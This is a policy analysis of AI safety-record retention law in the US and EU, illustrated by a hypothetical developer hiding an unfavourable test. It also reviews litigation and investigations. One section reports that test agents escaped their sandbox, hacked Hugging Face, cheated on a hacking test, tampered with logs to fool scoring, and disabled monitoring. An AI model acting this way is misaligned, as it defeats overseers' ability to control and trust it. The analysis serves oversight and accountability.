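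Calder might also have complied without keeping any transcripts, because outsiders can replicate a testing procedure from the task list, the settings and the scoring method. But rerunning the test wouldn't settle the argument over the 20 disputed successes, which depends on what the model did in those particular attempts.

The attorney general could have sued over any violation, but the largest penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a missing test file would seldom have qualified. Those penalties started at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their uses.

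### New York adopts the duty and then removes it

An early print of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Senate bill S. 6953-A, copied California's sentence almost word for word but covered the tests and results used in "any assessment of the frontier model". That is a little wider than SB 1047, and it would have weakened Calder's argument that only the last test counted. The print also set civil penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These applied to any breach of the section that contained the record duty, so the state would not have had to show that the missing records led to an injury.

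Governor Kathy Hochul signed a later version in December 2025. It still required developers to record tests and results in enough detail to replicate the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. But she signed it with the understanding that the legislature would amend it, a common practice in New York.

The amendment followed in March 2026. It repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It also moved the start date from 90 days after signing to 1 January 2027, with the repeal and replacement taking effect together, so the original duty to keep test records will never operate.

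Under the new article's main retention clause, a developer that redacts information from a document it publishes under the Act must describe and justify the redaction and "shall retain the unredacted information for five years".

The version that Hochul signed would have required Calder to keep the March scores because it had run the March test. The new version requires it to keep only what it writes into a public document and then redacts. If Calder leaves the March test out of that document, it has nothing to redact and does not have to keep the scores. A developer that publishes a long report with a few redactions therefore has to keep more than one that publishes a single sentence.

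Hochul said the changes were meant to build on California's newer law, SB 53, and give the two states a common standard. The text fits that explanation, since much of it follows SB 53 closely and the new article's legislative findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". Developers benefit from having one set of rules, but that is not an argument against keeping test records. New York could have adopted California's reporting rules and added a duty to store those records without changing what developers must publish.

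### What SB 53 and the new RAISE Act require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its retention clause, which is the same as New York's, requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from their published documents. The redaction has to protect something specific, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

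Suppose a paragraph in Calder's model report describes a hacking technique that worked, and Calder blacks out the details so that criminals can't copy it. Calder must keep the original paragraph for five years, but it doesn't have to keep the transcript of the attack.

Even this modest duty to keep redacted information carries no specific fine in New York or California. New York's penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. An attorney general could argue that a redacted document stops being "compliant" once the developer destroys the original text. That argument is weak because the document was compliant when the developer published it.

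Both states cap the fine for a first violation on the list at $1 million, and New York raises the cap to $3 million for each later one. These fines apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York Act also bars private lawsuits for violations, so an injured user could not sue Calder under it. She could still ask a court for an adverse inference under the ordinary rules on lost evidence, because the Act does not change existing rights and remedies.

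Illinois's Public Act 104-0538 goes further on audits, requiring developers to keep audit reports for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. These reports are valuable because outsiders write them and may include bad results that the company would prefer not to have on record. But if the auditor never learned about the March test, the report will not mention it, and Calder can delete the underlying files without breaking the retention clause.

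### When leaving out the result is the offence

Calder's one-sentence summary mentions only the May result. Hiding the March result might break the law, even though Calder is allowed to delete the files. Under the new RAISE Act, a large developer's report on a new model must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the developer did under its published safety framework, and their results, and California requires the same.

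Whether that is a violation depends partly on what counts as catastrophic risk. New York's definition requires a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight". In Calder's test, the model had to solve hacking tasks by itself, so the test probably measured that kind of risk. This would be less certain if the test had measured how much the model helps a human hacker, because the definition's clause on expert-level assistance lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not cyber weapons.

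Calder would also say that the March test was done on a different model from the retrained one it released. The attorney general could reply that both were versions of Calder 3 and that the refusals matter less if criminals can get past them.

The state could also invoke the ban on misleading statements, because someone who reads that Calder 3 solved 31% of the hardest tasks would not guess that an earlier version had solved 54%. However, both states exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Calder could cite the faulty tasks as an honest reason for leaving out the March score.

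The transcripts would be the best evidence on that point. Calder's excuse looks poor if they show that most of the 20 disputed successes were genuine, and sound if most were not. Neither statute's retention clause prevents Calder from deleting the transcripts before anyone asks for them.

### Breaking its own published promise

The most promising way to punish the deletion under current state law is to treat it as a violation of Calder's own safety framework. California and New York require large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and can fine those that don't follow their own.

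METR's template for such a framework includes the promise to keep a description of each evaluation and its results for ten years. If Calder publishes that promise and then destroys every description of the March test after 90 days, it has failed to comply with its framework. The state would not have to prove that anyone meant to hide evidence.

It may not cover the transcripts, though. Calder could keep a ten-page description of the March test, delete the 700 transcripts, and say it had done what it promised. The attorney general would have a stronger case if the framework also promised a random sample of transcripts on request, as METR's template does.

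Calder can also choose not to make the promise, which is the bigger difficulty. New York's Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors, cybersecurity and incident response, but record retention is not one of them. A cautious lawyer might advise Calder to promise "appropriate documentation", or to leave the subject out.

Calder could also withdraw a promise it had made. If the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The public would then at least know that Calder had stopped keeping its records, and a change made just before a bad result disappeared would look suspicious. But Calder would not need the state's approval. Laws that punish developers for breaking their promises, but don't require them to make particular ones, tend to reward vague drafting.

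### The FRONTIER Act's three retention clauses

Congress has considered more detailed duties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of them was the Democrat Lori Trahan. Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) that the bill came out of a larger proposal called the Great American AI Act.

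The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts frontier developers by size. A large developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Each group must also follow the rules for the groups below it.

Two of the bill's retention clauses are in section 4, on transparency. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. They would have to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as one of their models is in deployment, plus five years. Any frontier developer that redacts a published document would have to keep the redacted information for at least five years, as in California. It would also have to send the unredacted document to the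 Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create.

The audit clause matters because the auditor may have no copies of its own. For security, the developer may stop the auditor from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing materials. If the developer later deletes a test file that the auditor read on site, the auditor's report may be the only remaining evidence of what the file contained.

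Section 5 has the widest retention clause. A very large developer would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety measures are adequate and whether the developer follows them, and would report at least every six months. Section 5(l) would require both the developer and the IVO to keep each unredacted report "and materials supporting the report" for at least five years after the assessment.

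This could protect test transcripts, but it is unclear which ones count as "supporting." If the IVO read the March transcripts and relied on them, they are supporting materials. If it concluded that Calder's measures were adequate and mentioned the March test only to dismiss it, Calder could say that the transcripts were not supporting materials. The SEC's rule for auditors avoids this problem by also covering documents that are inconsistent with the conclusion. A file that Calder never showed the IVO would probably not count.

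### The missing letter in section 5

The bill's penalties do not fit its record-keeping duties. Under section 4, any violation can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day counts as another violation. If a court treated a missing audit report as a new violation each day, the penalty after five years could in theory reach about $1.8 billion, though a developer would argue that deleting the report was a single violation.

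Section 5(p)(2)(A) instead lists the subsections whose breach leads to a fine, which are (b), (e), (g), (h), (i), (j) and (k). It omits subsection (l), on recordkeeping. A very large developer that lost the auditor's report under section 4 could therefore be fined $1 million a day, while one that destroyed the test files supporting an IVO's report under section 5 would face no fine under that section.

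This looks like a drafting mistake. Subsection (k) lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, so a developer can't violate it. The next subsection, (l), does impose a duty on developers. The bill also cites its numbered definitions by letter in several places, which suggests that the drafters renumbered an earlier version without correcting every reference. If so, adding one letter would fix the problem. The list also omits subsection (n), which requires developers to give federal officials the unredacted report and supporting materials on request.

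Despite the omission, section 5(p)(2)(B) lets the Attorney General seek an injunction to enforce any part of the section, including (l). An injunction can't restore deleted files, but it could stop a developer from deleting files it still has if the government learned of the planned deletion in time.

Two other clauses might cover some deletions. A very large developer must give its IVO timely access to the records it reasonably needs, and breaching that duty does carry the fine. The government could probably fine Calder for refusing access if it deleted the March transcripts after the IVO asked for them. If Calder deleted them before the request, it would say it had given the IVO everything it had. The Under Secretary can also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which would be much harder without the original files.

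The bill is stricter with the IVO. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules under which an IVO loses its licence if it fails to meet its section 5 obligations, which include recordkeeping. So if Calder and its IVO both destroyed the same transcripts, the IVO could lose its licence, but Calder would face no fine.

The bill does not make destroying records a crime. Its only prison term, of up to ten years, is for wilfully violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. But the bill would make the existing obstruction law, Section 1519, easier to use. That law applies only to matters within a federal agency's jurisdiction, and the bill would give the Commerce Department clear authority over frontier safety. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent, but they would no longer have to rely on the Federal Trade Commission's general power over misleading claims.

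The FRONTIER Act is also stricter than the state laws about omitted results. A developer's report on a new model must include information on "each assessment" of catastrophic risk it conducted for that model under its framework, along with the results. The developer must not knowingly convey a false impression of them. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with cyber weapons, which New York's does not. Calder could therefore face penalties of up to $1 million a day for leaving out the March test, even though it might face none for deleting the test's transcripts.

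### Would a federal law override the states?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting to government.

An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill has no end date.

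Record retention is not on the list of blocked subjects, but the retention clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would still be at risk because they exist only to support disclosure. A rule about what a developer redacts from a document is of little use if the state can't require the developer to publish that document. Illinois's rule on audit reports would face the same problem.

A simpler state law might survive. For example, California could require developers to keep all their safety tests for ten years without requiring them to publish the tests or show them to an auditor. That law would not require disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Developers would argue that it was in effect a disclosure law, because the state wanted the records only so that it could demand them later. I think a court could easily accept that the state had the better reading of the text, but only until the state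 asked to see the files.

The word "new" is also ambiguous. Developers would say that it covers every state duty not found in federal law, including duties already in force. A state could reply that SB 53 predates the FRONTIER Act and so imposes nothing new. Section 9 exempts general laws that do not target AI developers, so ordinary state rules on destroying evidence would still apply.

The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September 2026. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The July text appears to be the latest version of the FRONTIER Act. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early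 January unless both houses pass it first.

Its supporters could reintroduce it with the missing letter restored. Democrats will control both houses from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what form their AI legislation would take, and said the states might move faster.

California is adding to its rules. In September 2026 Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026), which requires a state agency to set up a system for choosing and regulating independent verification organisations by January 2028. He also signed the California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), on registering AI auditors. Both laws will make it more important for developers to keep their files, because auditors can't check records that have been destroyed.

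### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and people often confuse their record-keeping requirements. A high-risk system has a sensitive use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A general-purpose model, such as Calder 3, can do many different tasks. Frontier developers mostly have to follow the rules for general-purpose models, unless they also sell a high-risk system.

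Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they operate. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Because the logs record use rather than safety tests, they might show how a hiring tool treated an applicant but not how the tool performed before its release.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under an annex to the Act, that documentation includes "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The word "all" makes this the closest thing in current AI legislation to a duty to keep adverse results. A company that kept the passing reports for its hiring tool and shredded the failing ones would have trouble defending itself, though it might argue that the failures concerned an earlier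 prototype and not the system it sold.

National authorities can fine a provider that breaches these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery.

The EU's most explicit rule on test logs will cover tests of software that sorts job applications, but not tests of a frontier model's hacking ability.

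### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the testing process and evaluation results, and providers must give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must evaluate their models, document adversarial testing such as red-teaming, and track, document and report serious incidents.

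Article 53 does not set a retention period for the provider. However, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, and Article 54 requires the representative to keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. American developers are therefore subject to a binding ten-year rule, and a copy of their documentation must be kept outside their own offices.

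The Commission published a more detailed Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and incident documents for at least five years. It also agrees to keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment. At Calder, those should include the decision to replace the March test with the May one.

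The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 and show by other means that they do.

Suppose Calder sells its model in Europe and deletes the March transcripts. If it keeps a full description of the test, including the 54% and the dispute over the scoring, it has probably complied, because neither the Act nor the Code expressly requires it to keep every transcript. If it also removes the March result from its documentation, it is much more likely to have violated the Act, which requires the results of the evaluation, including unfavorable ones.

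Calder's argument that March and May involved different models is also weaker in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and the developer's later changes count as part of the same model. Retraining Calder 3 to refuse hacking requests would therefore not make it a new model.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance, which could include the March transcripts. If Calder had deleted them months earlier under a routine schedule, it would argue that it no longer had them and had never been obliged to keep them. No court has ruled on that argument. The Commission would have a much easier case if Calder deleted the transcripts after receiving the request.

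Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can do so if a provider "intentionally or negligently" breached its duties, or if it gave incomplete or misleading answers to a request. Negligence is much easier to prove than the intent that Rule 37(e) requires for an adverse inference.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers and fine them since 2 August 2026.

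### The measures side by side

The last column applies each measure to a developer that deletes the files of an unfavourable test it never published.

| Measure | Record and period | Who keeps it | Maximum penalty for losing it | Status in December 2026 | Does the deletion break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Tests and results used in the safety assessment; availability plus five years | Developers of the largest models | From 10% of training compute cost, mainly if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | Vetoed in 2024 | Probably, if no replicable record of the test survives |
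| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Tests and results used in assessments; deployment plus five years | Large developers | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced before it took effect | Yes, if no replicable record survives |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Information redacted from published documents; five years | Frontier developers | None specified | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, unless it breaks the developer's framework |
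| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents; five years | Frontier developers | None specified | In force | No, unless it breaks the developer's framework |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | Audit reports, for deployment plus five years; redacted information, for five years | Large developers; all frontier developers | $1 million per violation per day | Bill | No, unless it breaks the developer's framework |
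| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | IVO reports and supporting materials; five years | Very large developers and IVOs | No fine for developers; IVOs can lose their licences | Bill | Only if the files supported a report |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Technical documentation, including test logs, for ten years; operating logs for at least six months | Providers | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Main duties start in December 2027 | Probably |
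| EU rules for general-purpose models | Documentation of tests and results; ten years for EU representatives and under the Code | Providers and their EU representatives | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force; fines since August 2026 | Yes, if the result also disappears from the documentation |

### Copies the developer cannot delete

Some of these laws protect information by giving the state a copy, which it will still have if the developer deletes its own. New York will require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. California's SB 53 contains a similar duty to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

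These summaries matter because some dangerous models are never released. Suppose Calder finds that a model is too good at hacking to release, but lets its own engineers use it. Calder publishes no model report, so it has no redactions to preserve. The quarterly summary may be the only record of the danger outside the company. Calder will write that summary and it will be short, but Calder can't quietly revise it two years later.

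The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports within 72 hours, and the RAISE Act will do the same from January. Neither separately requires developers to keep the logs behind a report. An official might therefore learn that Calder lost control of a model, ask for the monitoring data six months later, and find that it had expired.

Calder's January red-teaming of its chatbot probably did not assess a catastrophic risk under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, because one user poisoned by dangerous advice on medicines falls far short of the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Europe's Article 53 might require Calder to mention the red-teaming in its documentation, since that duty is not limited to catastrophic risks. In the United States, Calder could delete the transcripts in March without breaking any of these AI laws, unless its own framework had promised to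 keep them.

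## How have courts and investigators treated AI companies' records?

Courts have ordered AI companies to keep records and investigators have demanded them, but in the main public cases they acted only after a lawsuit or an accident. The longest dispute is over copyright and involves OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Safety records became a major target in autumn 2026, after models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. No court or regulator is publicly known to have found that a frontier developer destroyed its safety evaluation records.

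### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had used its articles to train AI models without permission. Other news publishers and book authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles them together. The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's stored conversations for copies of their articles. OpenAI kept many billions of conversations but deleted others, including those that users asked it to delete.

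In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages disputes over evidence in the litigation, to order OpenAI to stop all deletion. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats its users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not told her whether it would do so without an order, and the publishers had given her figures suggesting it was deleting a significant number of chats. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *Order*, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

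Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the order covered supposedly temporary chats. It also covered outputs to paying customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had previously kept those outputs for 30 days.

The next day OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that she was forcing it to disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. Wang denied the request two days later in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025). Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that at a hearing on 27 May she repeatedly told both sides that the order was not permanent and that nobody would make the chats public.

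OpenAI then appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the litigation. Its filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and argued that nothing in the record justified it. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

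People delete chats for many other reasons, so this inference is weak for any particular user. But Stein's point also applies to safety records, because someone who has used a chatbot to plan a crime has more reason than most to delete the conversation. The chats that survive may therefore understate how often people misuse a model.

In October 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement, Wang ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue preserving those from certain accounts the publishers had identified. The law firm Duane Morris, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), advised other companies to expect "expansive preservation demands" and to propose narrower arrangements that protect privacy.

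### Twenty million conversations

The publishers still had to get the logs. They had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. The publishers accepted the smaller sample. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that appeared relevant.

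In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, but she kept her order in place, and Stein upheld it in January 2026. He distinguished ChatGPT users, who had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, from people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded. He also held that a judge does not have to choose the least intrusive way of obtaining evidence.

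The irrelevant conversations helped show how common copying was. If OpenAI had handed over only the chats that contained news articles, the publishers could have counted them but not calculated a rate. For the same reason, an investigator looking into Calder's March hacking test would need records of all 200 attempts at the hardest tasks, the 92 failures as well as the 108 successes.

The sample could not include conversations that OpenAI had permanently erased before May 2025, and by Stein's reasoning, those may have been among the most interesting.

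### The deleted book datasets

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. OpenAI made them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, before authors sued the company. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026) describes the long dispute over why OpenAI deleted them.

In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyers told the authors that the company had stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and had later deleted them "due to their non-use". OpenAI said the same in a court filing the following month. But in January 2025 Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer at OpenAI, testified that lawyers had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel stopped him from saying more because of attorney–client privilege. In June the company tried to replace the two earlier documents with versions that did not mention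 non-use. By the end of July it said it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

Authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted its internal messages. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025) explains that proof of wilful infringement could raise damages to as much as $150,000 per work, and that OpenAI could also face penalties if a court found it had destroyed evidence while expecting a lawsuit.

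In early October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over most of the disputed Slack messages and emails because they did not contain legal advice, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). In November she ruled that OpenAI had given up its privilege over lawyers' messages about the deletion, partly because it kept changing its account. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025), a post on a blog about AI copyright cases, noted that the public still knew very little about the reasons for the deletion.

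Stein was uneasy about OpenAI's behaviour too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that he said at a January 2026 hearing that "it's not a good look" that the company had wavered. But on 6 February he set aside Wang's November order. He held that "non-use" was a fact that revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had not waived privilege by mentioning it. He agreed with Wang that the crime-fraud exception did not apply.

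Stein did not decide whether OpenAI should have kept the datasets. That would depend on whether OpenAI expected a lawsuit in 2022, and the lawyers' messages might have been the best evidence of that. The damage may be smaller than it first appeared, because OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, though the authors say these versions are incomplete.

A developer that deletes safety tests could rely on the same privilege. If Calder consults its lawyers before deleting the March transcripts, outsiders will probably never see the advice. They can still ask who made the decision and when, as the authors asked Trinh. Stein said OpenAI had been wrong to stop Trinh from answering questions about non-privileged facts. If Calder later defends itself by showing that its lawyers approved the deletion, it will generally have to reveal the related advice too.

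### Who had the logs of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. AI agents running on the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributed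 the delay of about a week to inadequate monitoring.

Each later account of the break-in relied on different records. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs the agents had left in a temporary environment for running code. That figure includes only the actions it could recover. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 could go back further because the company had evidence of agents misusing the same internal software since May.

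OpenAI also let three people from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, visit its offices for a total of six days. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI had defined, according to one of the three (Greenblatt, 2026). The earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their remit. They found that during that period about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the hacking test, and that 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

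They also found that agents had tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring software would accept their cheating. Record-keeping rules in other industries are designed to stop employees from altering files, but an AI developer also has to protect its records from the model it is testing.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served the company with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). State law lets him demand documents and testimony before he files a case. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

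The subpoena made it much riskier to delete anything relevant. In California, it is a misdemeanour to wilfully destroy a record to keep it out of an authorised investigation, knowing that it is about to be produced there. OpenAI had probably been obliged to preserve evidence for civil lawsuits since July, when it learned that its models had broken into another company.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says he relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him calling the Hugging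 Face break-in one of "80 known incidents".

If Bonta's numbers are right, OpenAI had told the public about roughly a third of the incidents it knew of. But the two figures may rest on different definitions of losing control, and no court has tested either. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and said the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

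The complaint is mainly about disclosure and safeguards. OpenAI could acknowledge 80 incidents only because it had some record of them, so by Bonta's own account the evidence had survived.

### The FTC's demands

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. These work like subpoenas, and the agency can issue them before deciding whether to sue. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, which reported them in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

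*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. The agency has power over unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. To prove deception, it would compare what a company told customers with what the company knew, so an advertisement may matter as much as an incident log.

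The FTC's standard demand requires the recipient to suspend any routine destruction of documents relevant to the investigation, and cites section 1519, the obstruction offence. If the FTC used its usual wording here, OpenAI and Anthropic had to stop deleting relevant transcripts even if their own policies required it. They could not restore transcripts they had already deleted, and the demand would not make that earlier deletion illegal.

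Stanciuc also reports that the FTC plans to send demands to outside AI organisations. If those organisations include evaluators, their notes and reports could show what a developer knew even if the developer has lost its own files.

### The European Commission's questions

By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. It is unclear whether these questions were formal requests under Article 91 of the AI Act. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

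A company that kept deleting relevant files after a formal request would be taking a serious risk, because an incomplete answer can lead to a fine. The Act does not expressly require a company to suspend deletion when it receives questions, though, and the risk is smaller when the questions are informal.

The Commission may also lack authority over the most important evidence. OpenAI said that an internal research prototype it never intended to release drove most of the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model. The Commission can more easily claim authority over the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was a commercial product.

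### Has a developer destroyed safety records?

There is no publicly known finding that a frontier developer destroyed safety evaluation records, and the best-known state lawsuits against OpenAI accuse it of other things. In June 2026, Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of concealing serious risks and "suppressing internal safety warnings". Suppressing a warning can mean ignoring it or keeping it from the public, without deleting it. California's main complaint about OpenAI's openness is likewise that it misled people.

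OpenAI deleted users' chats and training datasets of books, but these were not records of safety tests. The chats were mostly ordinary conversations, though some might have shown how people misused ChatGPT.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has destroyed safety records. Outsiders have no list of the tests a developer has run, so they would seldom notice a missing record. The subpoenas are only about two months old, so investigators may not yet have looked for gaps.

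Still, the limited evidence suggests that the leading companies keep a lot of records. Anthropic still had its old transcripts when it looked for break-ins, and OpenAI could trace its agents' behaviour back to May. Supporters of a retention duty therefore have no Enron-like scandal over destroyed AI test records to cite, and have to argue from companies' incentives and from what happened in other industries.

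### What was saved, and when

None of the orders and demands came early enough to protect records from the start. Wang issued her preservation order almost 17 months after The Times sued. By 26 May 2026, agents at OpenAI had used a flaw in its internal software to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. California's subpoena arrived four months later. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, as Calder does, the records from 26 May would have been gone by 24 August.

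OpenAI's first reported step to preserve evidence came on 5 July, six days before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's production systems. Its engineers found that someone or something had taken control of the internal software, so they took it offline and saved its storage. They were responding to a technical failure, not to a request from an investigator, and the managers responsible for incidents did not yet understand what the agents had been doing.

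Engineers with less time or a tighter storage budget might have wiped the system and reinstalled it. Staff had investigated after an earlier alert on 27 June but let the test continue.

Monitoring can also fail while a model is running, and a subpoena cannot recover logs that were never written. Bonta's complaint, as Boone reports, cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. METR now wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts and to be able to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would have no transcripts if the developer recorded only the scores, and they could not run the models if it deleted the weights.

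## What must be kept for a safety test to be checked years later?

To check an old safety test, an outsider needs to know what the developer tested, how it ran the test, what the model did in every attempt, and how the developer calculated the score from those attempts. Testing software already saves most of this, and storing it costs little. Proving that nobody has altered the files is harder, and proving that no test is missing is harder still.

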